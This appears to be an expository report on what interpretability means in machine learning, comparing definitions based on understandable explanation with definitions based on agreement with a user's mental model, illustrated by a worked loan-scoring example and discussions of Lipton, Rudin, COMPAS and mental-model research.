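# What Interpretability Means: Explanation in Understandable Terms and Agreement with a Human Mental Model

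## The question and the basic terms

Interpretability is the quality of a machine-learning system that lets a person understand how the system works or why it produced a particular output. People ask for it mostly where outputs have serious consequences, as in medicine, criminal justice and lending, and where high accuracy does not settle other concerns, such as whether the system discriminates. The system is a model, which is a function that a computer has fitted to past data. It turns an input, such as an applicant's payment record, into an output, such as a credit score.

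Researchers do not agree on anything more precise than that rough description. Lipton (2016) reviewed the machine-learning literature in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* and found diverse motives for wanting interpretability and many attributes that supposedly confer it. He concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas, and that anyone who calls a model interpretable should first define the term. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, found researchers relying on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* that existing definitions still provide no formal way to check whether a model is interpretable, and no principles for designing one that is.

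The choice of definition matters because different definitions pick out different models as interpretable. Lipton shows that this affects even a claim many people take as obvious, that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an interpretable model is one that a person can take in whole, a linear model with enough inputs fails, and a compact neural network may do better. If every input and weight must have an intuitive meaning, a linear model fails when its inputs are elaborate engineered quantities. If the requirement is to understand the training procedure, a linear model does much better than a deep network, because mathematicians can prove that its training converges on a unique solution. Lipton adds that human beings meet none of these definitions. They explain their decisions afterwards,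 and the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision.

Definitions also differ on whether interpretability depends on a person. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats interpretability as primarily a feature of a model's mathematical form, independent of the data and of anyone's knowledge of the domain. Under this definition, a researcher can judge much of a model's interpretability by reading its equations, code and documentation. *GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for unifying explanation methods, instead defines a model's interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the parts of it relevant to a question, so a researcher needs an observer to assess it.

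Two kinds of definition make interpretability depend on a person, either on whether someone can explain the model to her in terms she understands or on whether the model matches what she already expects. A model can meet one kind of definition and not the other, even if it is small enough to print in full.

### A lender and a loan officer

Credit is a good example because lenders already have to explain their decisions. In *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach write that two American statutes, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, require these explanations, and that the industry therefore relies mainly on models simple enough to serve as their own explanation. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, has trained its models with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. According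 to Lipton, the company cites interpretability as a reason.

Suppose, then, a lender whose model uses two facts about each applicant: an income band *i*, from 1 (lowest) to 4, and a number of missed payments *m*, from 0 to 2. The model computes

score = 2*i* − 3*m*

and approves the loan if the score is 4 or more. A loan officer works alongside the model but has never seen the formula. From the decisions that have crossed her desk, she believes that the rule is "approve if *i* is at least 2 and *m* is at most 1". Four bands and three payment records make 12 possible cases.

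| Income band *i* | Missed payments *m* | Score | Model's decision | Officer expects | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | reject | reject | yes |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | reject | reject | yes |
| 1 | 2 | −4 | reject | reject | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | approve | approve | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | reject | approve | **no** |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | reject | reject | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | approve | approve | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | reject | approve | **no** |
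| 3 | 2 | 0 | reject | reject | yes |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | approve | approve | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | approve | approve | yes |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | reject | reject | yes |

The model approves four (*i*, *m*) cases: (2,0), (3,0), (4,0) and (4,1). The officer expects it to approve six, these four plus (2,1) and (3,1).

The condition 2*i* − 3*m* ≥ 4 is the same as *i* ≥ 2 + 1.5*m*, so each missed payment raises the income an applicant needs by a band and a half. An applicant with no missed payments needs band 2. With one missed payment he needs 3.5, which in practice means band 4, and with two he needs band 5, which does not exist. The officer is right about applicants with no missed payments and those with two, but she misses the trade-off between income and missed payments. She would also have trouble noticing her mistake, because all four kinds of approval fit her rule. She could discover it only from a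 rejected applicant in band 2 or 3 with exactly one missed payment.

### Explanations, and how they can fail

An explanation is something said or shown to a person to help them understand a model or one of its outputs. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour in general, while a local explanation gives the reasons for one decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim use a rejected loan application as their example of the local kind. The formula and its cut-off are a global explanation of the lender's model. A local explanation for the applicant at (3,1) is that his income added six points and his missed payment subtracted three, which left him one point short of the cut-off.

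The formula is enough to explain a model this small. Large neural networks have no comparably simple formula, so people often use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces for a finished model. LIME, a well-known method, generates many variations on a single input, records the model's output for each, and fits a small linear model to the results. The weights of the small model then serve as a local explanation of the large one. Another approach trains a second model to write explanations in words. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions and another learned to produce commentary like that which human players had given on their own strategy. The commentary could sound sensible without describing how the first model chose its actions.

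*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and "plausibility" for how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either without the other. Suppose the officer tells the applicant at (3,1) that the lender turns down anybody who has missed a payment. He will probably believe her, and her statement holds in seven of the eight cases with a missed payment. It is still unfaithful, because the model contains no such rule and approves (4,1). Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when someone acts on it, as a judge might when using a forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives an example of the opposite failure, a model's raw weights printed as matrices,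 which are perfectly faithful but nearly useless to a human reader.

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output for a given input. Lipton's strict version requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, use a looser version, which requires only that a person can predict the model's behaviour on new inputs by any method. The lender's model meets the strict version for anyone who has the formula and can do school arithmetic. The officer doesn't have the formula, so she can't do the calculations, but she still predicts most of the 12 cases correctly.

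Researchers test for the loose version in two ways. In forward simulation, a person sees an input, usually with some explanation, and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, as Hase and Bansal run it, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predicts what the model will do with an altered version of that input. For instance, after learning that the model rejected (3,1), the person might predict whether it would approve the same man with a clean record.

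Researchers disagree about how simulatability relates to faithfulness. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which a human makes the predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) treats it as a different concern, shifting the focus from what happens inside the model to how useful the explanation is. The lending example supports separating the two, because the officer predicts well from a rule that the model does not use.

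### Mental models

Her rule is what psychologists call a mental model, an internal representation of how something works that a person uses to predict it and make sense of it. The idea goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that thinking works by imitation. A person translates outside events into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into an expectation about the world. An engineer can thus find out that a bridge will bear a train without building several to test. Craik compared this to Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations so that its output rises and falls with the water level. A model of this sort has to share the relations that matter for the purpose at hand, and it can differ in everything else. Craik added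 that these differences mean a model is bound to break down somewhere, as the officer's rule does at (2,1) and (3,1).

A more detailed theory came decades later from Philip Johnson-Laird, who began by asking how people understand what others tell them. *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) recounts his theory that listeners build a small-scale model whose structure matches that of the situation as far as possible. *Differences between Spatial and Visual Mental Representations* gives an example. Someone hears that A is left of B and that B is right of C. She may picture the row A, C, B and conclude that A is left of C. But the row C, A, B also fits both statements, so they don't establish the order of A and C. A person who stops at the first picture will be sure that A is left of C without having grounds for it.

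Johnson-Laird and Ragni report mistakes of this type that nearly everyone makes with great confidence, so confidence in a mental model is poor evidence that it is right. In one example, people learn that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and watching television, or else Mark is standing at the window and looking out at the garden. They then learn that Jane is kneeling. Most infer that she is watching television, but the statement about Mark could be the true one, and Jane could then be kneeling without watching television. According to the theory, people make this error because their quick models represent what is true in each possibility and leave out what is false.

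In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Donald Norman, then at the University of California, San Diego, studied the mental models that people form of machines by watching them use calculators, text editors, cameras and other devices. Their models were incomplete and unstable. People forgot details, confused similar devices, and kept habits that they themselves called superstitions. Calculator users pressed the CLEAR key several times before each new problem, even on machines that did not need clearing. Norman thought this rather sensible, since one crude rule worked on every calculator and users did not have to remember which ones needed clearing. He wrote that mental models are usually not technically accurate, but they "must be functional".

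He also distinguished four things that anyone measuring a mental model has to keep separate: the system itself, *t*; a designer's or teacher's accurate account of it, *C(t)*; the user's mental model, *M(t)*; and the researcher's reconstruction of that mental model, *C(M(t))*. In the lending example, the formula on paper is *C(t)*, and the one-line version of the officer's rule is *C(M(t))*. Her actual mental model, *M(t)*, is likely to be vaguer and to include doubts about parts of the rule. Only observation and experiment can show how closely the one-line version matches it.

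Wortman Vaughan and Wallach apply a related distinction to machine learning. A structural mental model helps a person understand how a system works, while a functional one helps a person use it without necessarily knowing how it works. The officer's mental model is functional, but she would begin to form a structural one if someone showed her the trade-off between income and missed payments.

### Two meanings of alignment

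Writers who define interpretability by a person's mental model often speak of "alignment", which in AI usually refers to whether models behave in line with human goals and values. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) use the word in this sense in *Interpretability as Alignment*, but they also discuss "cognitive alignment", which is whether a model's explanations fit the categories in which people think.

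The fit can be in behaviour, as when the model approves the applicants the officer expects it to approve. It can also be in concepts, meaning properties a person can name, such as "round" or "overdue", rather than raw inputs such as pixels. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a model whose concept "red" matches what a person means by red. Neither kind of fit makes a model good. If a lender replaced the formula with the officer's own rule, the model would always behave as she expected, but the rule might still be unfair to applicants or cause the bank heavy losses. In definitions of interpretability, and in the rest of this report, alignment means only the match between a machine's behaviour or concepts and a person's.

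By that standard, the lender's model falls short for this officer on two of 12 cases. But a colleague could explain the whole model to her in a couple of minutes, in words she uses every day. Whether the model is interpretable depends on which of two definitions we use.

Doshi-Velez and Kim adopted the explanation-centred definition for machine learning, under which a system is interpretable if it can be explained or presented to a person in terms the person understands.

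On the mental-model definition, a system is interpretable to the extent that its behaviour or its concepts match the person's mental model of it.

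## Interpretability as explanation in understandable terms

Doshi-Velez and Kim adapted their definition of interpretability from Merriam-Webster, which defined "interpret" as explaining or presenting something in understandable terms. They applied this to machine-learning systems and specified that the explanation must be understandable to a human. They admitted that nobody had a formal definition of explanation, but they described when people need explanations and proposed tests for whether an explanation has worked. Most of the definition's strength comes from that description and those tests.

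### When people need an explanation

Many systems are used without explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention ad servers, postal-code sorters and aircraft collision avoidance systems, all of which run without human intervention. Explanations are unnecessary if a system's mistakes have no serious consequences, or if engineers have studied the problem so well and tested the system so thoroughly in real use that people trust it despite its imperfections. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete. The objective then leaves out something that matters, so a good score can't show whether the system handles it properly.

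Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is and take that into account. A lender that wants to be fair has a harder problem, because it may be unable to write down everything it means by fairness, and it can't measure a model against what it hasn't written down. Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe a clinical system that may optimise cholesterol control and ignore whether patients will keep to the treatment, and complex systems whose possible failures safety engineers can't list in full. If someone knows about a requirement that the objective leaves out, an explanation gives them a chance to notice that it is missing.

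Lipton had similarly traced the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between the measures that researchers train and test on and the consequences of using a model in the world. One of his examples is a model that predicted patients' risk of dying from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to those who also had asthma. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that treatment away from them. Testing the model on more past patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, since the asthmatic patients among them had also received the extra treatment. A doctor who reads that asthma lowers the predicted risk can see that something is wrong.

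This example also favours defining interpretability as explanation rather than as agreement with what people expect. The asthma rule contradicts what a doctor would expect, but she can easily understand it. Explanations are most valuable where a model departs from expectation, and the explanation-based definition can still count the model as interpretable there.

### Three levels of test

Doshi-Velez and Kim classify evaluations of interpretability by how much they involve people. An application-grounded evaluation uses real users doing the real task. Researchers might give doctors a diagnostic model with explanations and measure whether their diagnoses improve, or give students a system that offers homework hints and measure whether they do better on a later test. The comparison should include explanations that people write for each other. Application-grounded evaluations provide the most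 direct evidence, but they are also the most expensive because they take up experts' time.

A human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can take part. Forward simulation is one such test. Researchers can also show people pairs of explanations and have them pick the better one. A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher chooses a formal property to stand in for interpretability, such as how few inputs a model uses, and shows that a new method does better on that property. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the property is a good stand-in, but they also allow it for early-stage methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

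Evidence from the least demanding level of evaluation is therefore strongest when it follows tests with people, but researchers often skipped those tests. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) found that some researchers measured an explanation's complexity by its size, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of rules. Only a few of the papers they reviewed considered how much the user knew about the task, and none ran real experiments on how long people needed to understand an explanation.

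### One refusal and the variants of the definition

Suppose the lender refused the applicant at (3,1), who scored 3, and the loan officer tells him, "Without the missed payment the score would be 6 and the loan approved." This is true, since 2 × 3 − 0 = 6, and he understands all the words. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, the officer has made the decision interpretable to him. He would also pass their version of counterfactual simulation, in which a person must work out what change to the input would change the output.

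Other researchers have added requirements. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, uses a definition from a survey by Biran and Cotton, in which interpretability is "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". Under this definition, the applicant must understand what caused the refusal, so an understandable story is not enough. Miller treats explanation as only one way to achieve this, along with designing systems whose decisions are easier to understand in the first place.

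He also describes Halpern and Pearl's formal account of causes. Roughly, a set of facts caused an event if the facts and the event both occurred, if the event would not have occurred had the facts been different, and if the set contains nothing irrelevant. The missed payment meets these conditions at (3,1). So does the applicant's income, because in band 4 he would have scored 5 and got the loan. The officer's sentence gives only one of the two causes, which Miller says is normal in everyday explanation. But she can't give the same explanation to every applicant she refuses. An applicant at (1,1) would score only 2 with a clean record, so his missed payment by itself was not the cause of his refusal. At (1,2), neither a clean record nor the top income band would be enough alone to get the loan.

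The causal definition also separates an explanation from a justification. Biran and Cotton use "justification" to mean the reasons why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it. "People who miss payments default more often" would, if true, justify the lender's penalty, but the applicant could accept it and still not know whether the penalty had changed his outcome.

Guidotti and colleagues keep the dictionary definition but describe an explanation as an interface between people and a decision-maker. It must be both comprehensible and an accurate proxy for the decision-maker. They call this accuracy fidelity and measure it by how often an interpretable model gives the same output as the black box it imitates (a black box is a model whose workings the user can't see or can't follow). The rule "approve anyone in band 2 or higher with no missed payments" is simpler than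 the lender's formula and agrees with it in 11 of the 12 cases. The officer's sentence to the applicant isn't such a proxy, because it covers only his case and one alternative.

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) treats comprehensibility and accuracy as conflicting goals. It uses "interpretability" only for the first, which requires descriptions that are simple enough for the user and in a vocabulary meaningful to the user. The other goal is completeness, and an explanation is more complete when it lets someone anticipate the system's behavior in more situations. The officer's sentence is very easy to understand but very incomplete, while the formula is complete and only slightly harder to understand. The conflict becomes severe with neural networks. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic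 operations on a single image. A printout of all of these would be a complete explanation, but nobody could use it.

Gilpin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge an explanation method on explanations ranging from the simplest to the most complete, and that users should be able to get more detail. They call it unethical to win people's trust with a simplified description whose limits those people can't understand. They also cite Herman's warning that people tend to favour simpler explanations, so researchers who rely on people's judgements may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim's test in which people choose the better of two explanations is vulnerable to this problem. Their simulation tests are less vulnerable, because a pleasing explanation does well in them only if it helps people predict correctly.

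An explanation must also be of some use to the person who receives it. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) define the field as using models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data. They count knowledge as relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a particular problem. They combine relevance with predictive accuracy, which is how well the model fits the world, and descriptive accuracy, which is how well the explanation fits the model. The officer's sentence has perfect descriptive accuracy as far as it goes, but it doesn't show whether applicants with a missed payment really are worse risks, which is a matter of predictive accuracy.

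The explanation's relevance depends on what the applicant wants. It is a good answer if he wants to know why the lender refused him. But he can't undo a missed payment, so if he wants to know how to get a loan, it would help him more to hear that moving up to band 4 would be enough. An auditor looking for discrimination would need the formula and figures on whom it rejects. Murdoch and colleagues make the same point about genetics, where a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model. They add that these interpretations should be consistent with one another, even when each is tailored to its audience.

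*Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) likewise makes interpretation specific to a domain, a problem and an audience, and extends it to insights about the data as well as the model. Merry and colleagues object to definitions of this kind by asking "Understandable to whom?", but these versions already require the user of the definition to name the audience. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest finding out which "cognitive chunks", or basic units of explanation, that audience has. They expect these to differ between people. For example, a clinician can take in "neurological disorder" as one unit where someone else would need a list of diseases.

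### Transparent models and explanations after the fact

The officer's explanation came entirely from a formula that she could, in principle, have given the applicant. Most models can't be explained so easily, and Lipton divides the field by how researchers respond to this problem. Transparency concerns how the model works, whether as a whole (simulatability), part by part (decomposability) or in its training (algorithmic transparency). Post-hoc interpretability concerns what else people can learn from a trained model. Besides methods like LIME, it includes explanation by example, such as supporting a cancer diagnosis by pointing to similar tumours. Post-hoc methods are attractive because they can be applied to opaque models without reducing their accuracy.

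*On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) reports that Biran and Cotton made nearly the same distinction between interpretable models and the interpretation and justification of predictions. Doshi-Velez and Kim's wording covers both, since one can present a transparent model and explain an opaque one.

Transparent models and post-hoc explanations can both mislead. A person can read a transparent model correctly and still draw a false conclusion about the world. Lipton points out that a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Among post-hoc methods, he warns about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that would most affect the output if they changed, because changing a single pixel can yield a very different map. He worries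 most about explanations optimised to satisfy people, and compares them to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" and "originality" often disguises racial or gender discrimination.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants to give up post-hoc explanation where the stakes are high. She thinks interpretability can have no all-purpose definition because what makes a model interpretable varies by domain. Usually, the designers of an interpretable model restrict its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain. For instance, the designers of a credit-scoring model might require that the score never fall as income rises. An interpretable model serves as its own explanation, so there is no separate account that could misdescribe it.

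Rudin writes that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation agreed with the black box on everything, the lender could use the explanation and throw away the box. So an explanation of a box that people still need must be wrong somewhere, and they can't tell where. The simple rule that matched the lender's model in 11 of 12 cases is wrong only about applicants in band 4 with one missed payment. The rule turns them down, but the model approves them. Such an applicant who relied on the rule would not apply.

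An imitation can also match a model's outputs while using different factors. Rudin imagines a model that uses age and criminal history to forecast whether released prisoners will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so a second model could imitate the first quite well by using race. Someone who relied on the second model to explain the first would then wrongly conclude that the first rated a man as high-risk because he is black. She believes that ProPublica, an American news organisation, made this kind of error when it analysed COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use. Its reporters fitted a linear model that included race and took this as evidence that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may not use race, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.

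Rudin's argument holds for the explanations she has in mind, separate models that imitate a black box across its whole range, but not for every statement about a single decision. What the officer told the applicant is exactly true, though a lender couldn't decide loans with it alone. Likewise, anyone who can run a large network can change one input, run it again and truthfully report the result. Such reports may leave out a great deal, and Rudin objects to that too. She shows maps that highlight the evidence in one photograph for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute". The maps look almost identical, so neither helps anyone understand why the network would choose "Siberian husky".

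Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant, and a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. Because the COMPAS form is so long, more than half the forms will contain an error if staff mistype 1% of the entries. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms that Rudin and her colleagues tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. They gained much more by interpreting the results, which helped them find mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where it came from.

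This evidence comes mostly from problems whose inputs are meaningful quantities, such as ages and past offences. The lender's problem is of this kind, so the lender has little excuse for using a black box. For images, where deep networks perform much better, Rudin says only that designers can build in "some forms of interpretability" without losing accuracy. Murdoch and colleagues say that predictive and descriptive accuracy often conflict, and give image analysis as their example.

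The two camps have also confused their readers. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey written from Rudin's side of the argument, complains that papers about interpretability sometimes have "explainability" in their titles, and vice versa. Miller uses the two words as synonyms. Gilpin and colleagues require an explainable model to be both interpretable and complete.

### Whether the definition is circular

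Labels are used inconsistently, and general definitions also give little guidance on how to recognise interpretation, explanation or understanding in a machine. For *XAI Handbook* (XAI is short for "explainable AI"), Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021) looked up "interpretation" and "explanation" in six reference works. Five of the six define interpretation in terms of explaining, and most define an explanation as something that makes a thing clear or understandable.

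Definitions from the research literature also fail to separate interpretability clearly from explanation. Palacio and colleagues quote one that defines interpretability as how easy it is to understand an explanation. Another defines explanation as the degree to which a person can understand the reasons behind a decision, which is almost word for word how Biran and Cotton define interpretability. Guidotti and colleagues noticed a related weakness in the definition they had adopted, which assumes that the terms in an explanation need no explanation. But the applicant at (3,1) might well wonder whether a payment three days late counts as "missed".

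Palacio and colleagues try to avoid this circularity by starting from plain facts, which for a machine-learning model are the numbers and equations that make it up. They define explanation as the process of describing such facts in a way that helps a person understand something related to them, and interpretation as "the assignment of meaning" to the explanation. In the lender's case, the facts include the weight of −3 on missed payments. We could explain this by saying that one missed payment took three points off the applicant's score. To interpret that explanation, we would say that the missed payment mattered more than a difference of one whole income band and was enough to have his application rejected.

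The distinction is useful for popular methods such as LIME and SHAP, which both produce a weight for each input, often shown to users as a coloured heatmap. LIME's weights represent each input's influence in the neighbourhood of one case, while SHAP's approximate each input's average contribution to the prediction. Two heatmaps could therefore look alike but mean different things. Palacio and colleagues hold that neither set of weights supports a causal reading, and they want anyone who proposes a method to state what its output means.

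Their proposal separates interpretation from explanation, but it defines explanation using the word "understand", which they don't define. They do say that an explanation should use terms the listener knows, and that taking account of her mental model helps her understand faster. They call a match with that mental model desirable but not indispensable, because in their view it does not change the content of the interpretation.

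Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021), in *What Is Interpretability?*, define interpretation as taking an explanation that someone finds hard to understand and producing another that she finds easier. They argue that even a very complex neural network can be explained in the senses that philosophers of science recognise, and that complexity makes the explanation harder to understand but no less an explanation. In the lending example, the formula already explains the refusal, and the officer interprets that explanation when she works out that a clean record would have brought the score to 6.

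"Understandable" is also undefined here, but the account only needs to compare explanations, and researchers can test that. They could give the formula to one group of applicants and the officer's sentence to another, then ask both groups to predict the model's decisions. The sentence might work just as well for the case at (3,0), while the formula should work much better over all 12. Doshi-Velez and Kim's evaluations can thus tie "understandable" to what people manage to do, which their wording can't. Definitions have to stop somewhere, and a task that people either pass or fail is a reasonable place to stop. The choice of task still matters, since the formula and the sentence would each do better on a different one.

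### Whether anyone needs the concept

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that defining interpretability is worth the trouble. She argues that people want interpretability for other ends, such as being justified in relying on a model or keeping it from discriminating, and that they can often achieve these more directly by testing the model on new cases, comparing its results across groups of people, or examining its training data. If these methods are enough, people don't need to agree on what "interpretable" means.

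Good evidence supports her view. Guidotti and colleagues report another of ProPublica's findings about COMPAS, that among people who did not reoffend, it had classed black people as high-risk twice as often as white people. This finding compares outcomes and requires no explanation of how COMPAS works, so Rudin's criticism of the linear model does not affect it. Guidotti and colleagues also describe a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to screen applicants in the 1970s and 1980s. The program made no reference to ethnicity, but its use of surnames and places of birth lowered the chances of women and ethnic minorities. An assurance that it ignored ethnicity would have been easy to understand and literally correct, but would not have helped anyone the program had treated unfairly.

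Defenders of interpretability concede that it is not always needed. Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt well-tested systems, and Lipton observes that if trust just means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model needs no interpretation.

The best answer to Krishnan comes from incompleteness, because direct tests cover only the problems that somebody has thought to test for. The pneumonia model would have passed a test of accuracy on past patients, and the hospital would have had no reason to test it separately on asthmatics until someone had seen what it did with asthma. Rudin gives a similar example from the courts. COMPAS takes no account of how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and she suspects that many don't know this. They would see the omission at once in a transparent model. Once an explanation has exposed a fault, engineers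 can write a test for it and rely on that test from then on. Krishnan's argument is therefore strongest for mature systems whose failures are well understood, and weakest for new ones.

Direct tests also give the applicant at (3,1) nothing to act on. Even if the lender's statistics showed that its model is accurate and treats every group alike, he wouldn't know why it had refused him. Lipton writes that for people to contest a decision, its explanation must rest on claims that could turn out to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they do. The officer's sentence contains such a claim. The applicant can check it against his bank statements, and if he made the payment on time, the lender has to correct his record to *m* = 0 and approve the loan.

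## Interpretability as agreement with a person's mental model

The explanation that the loan officer gave the applicant at (3,1) also changed what she believes. She used to think that one missed payment did no harm to anybody in band 2 or above. Now that she knows this applicant was turned down because of one, she adopts a stricter rule, "approve if *i* is at least 2 and *m* is 0". Her old rule agreed with the lender's model on 10 of the 12 possible cases, and the new one agrees on 11. She now gets (2,1) and (3,1) right but gets (4,1) wrong, because she expects the model to turn down that applicant and it approves him.

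She understood everything she heard, and none of it was false, so the episode is a success under the explanation-centred definition. The mental-model definition also takes her new mistake into account, which is a good reason to take it seriously. People explain a system so that someone else will have an accurate mental model of it, and under this definition, interpretability depends on whether that person has one. The definition also covers accurate mental models that people have formed from experience, without any explanation.

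*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) describes the usual aim of interpretability as aligning a user's mental model of how a system will behave with how it actually behaves. It cites research in which this alignment helped people and models perform better together and users debug a model.

On this wording, the person does not have to think that the system is right. A doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous will disagree with the pneumonia model, in which asthma lowers the predicted risk. But once she has read about this effect, she can correctly anticipate what the model will do with an asthmatic patient, so her mental model of the system matches the system.

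### Scoring agreement

If a system is interpretable "to the extent that" it matches a mental model, there should be a way to measure the match. *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (2021) formalizes this by calling a model completely human-interpretable if it gives almost the same result as a human decision process on almost all data samples. One parameter sets how close the results must be, and another sets how many samples may fall outside that limit. If we allow disagreement on a tenth of the lender's cases, the officer's old rule fails because it is wrong on 17% of them, and her new rule passes because it is wrong on only 8%.

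However, this version requires only that some possible human process match the model, even if the officer's does not. Anyone who did the arithmetic would match the lender's model on all 12 cases, so the model qualifies whatever the officer believes. The paper also concedes that finding a matching process is very difficult in general, since people can recognise the same object in more than one way. Testing one person is much easier, because we can ask her what she expects.

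We then have to decide what to ask the officer. *New Perspective of Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines "human predictability" as how easily a person can predict the change in a model's output when its input changes. Suppose we ask her how one more missed payment would change the model's decision for each applicant who has missed none or one. Using her old rule, she answers only four of the eight questions correctly. In bands 2 and 3, she expects the model to reject applicants at the second missed payment, but it rejects them at the first, so she is wrong about the effect of both.

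The score also depends on who applies. Suppose 80 out of 100 applicants have a clean record, 16 have missed one payment and 4 have missed two, with each group spread evenly over the four income bands.

| What the officer believes | Correct over the 12 cases | Correct about one more missed payment | Correct over 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule: *i* at least 2, *m* at most 1 | 10 | 4 of 8 | 92 |
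| New rule: *i* at least 2, *m* is 0 | 11 | 6 of 8 | 96 |
| "The lender rejects everybody" | 8 | 5 of 8 | 36 |
| The formula | 12 | 8 of 8 | 100 |

An officer who thought that the lender rejected everybody would still be right about 8 of the 12 cases. She would also predict the effects of a missed payment better than the old rule does. Such a score therefore means little unless the researcher says which cases it covers, how common they are, and how well someone who knew nothing about the model would do. The old rule scores 92 over the 100 applicants because the cases it gets wrong are rare, which also helps explain why the officer had never noticed her mistake.

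The officer's new rule is the same rule used earlier as a simple imitation of the lender's model, where its score of 11 out of 12 measured the fidelity of an explanation. The only difference is that the rule is now in her head rather than on paper.

### Mental fit and prior knowledge

Researchers in rule learning, who extract if-then rules from data, have long used the term "mental fit". *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) traces the claim that rules offer a good mental fit to decision-making problems to van den Eijkel (1999) and *Combining Mental Fit and Data Fit for Classification Rule Selection* (Weihs and Sondhauss, 2003).

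Fürnkranz and colleagues use "mental fit" to mean how well a form of representation suits its purpose, which is narrower than the agreement with a mental model that the phrase suggests. A lending policy written as rules would have a better mental fit than the same policy written as a matrix of weights, whether or not the loan officer would have expected those particular rules.

They also distinguish two properties that are easily confused in talk of "agreement". One model is more *comprehensible* than another if a person makes fewer mistakes applying it to new cases. It is more *justifiable* if it violates fewer of the constraints that the person's prior knowledge imposes. A model on which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is very easy to apply, but it doesn't fit what people know about weather.

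By contrast, the lender's formula satisfies two constraints that the officer probably believes in: a higher income should never hurt an applicant, and a missed payment should never help him. The formula is therefore fully justifiable to her on these points, but she still predicted two of the 12 decisions wrongly. A bank has good reason to check a model against what its staff know about lending, since a conflict may expose an error. But only comparing the system with the officer's mental model of it shows whether she knows what it will do.

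Fürnkranz and colleagues count both properties as aspects of interpretability. They also hold that a model that conflicts with users' prior knowledge will have little practical value to them. This seems too strong, because people can learn from a model that contradicts what they believe, as long as they can find out why.

Fürnkranz and colleagues found no general preference for shorter rules among 390 participants, who made nearly 3,000 judgements about rules from four domains. In two of the domains, people preferred longer rules. This counts against an assumption often made in rule learning, that the shortest rules suit people best. But the participants were judging how plausible the rules were, so the result is evidence about which rules people accept, not how well they can predict a model.

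### Learning from examples

People also build mental models from the cases they see. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that typical examples, or prototypes, are rarely enough to convey the gist of complex data. To build better mental models, users also need what they call criticism, which shows what the prototypes leave out. Their method, MMD-critic, selects both prototypes and criticism.

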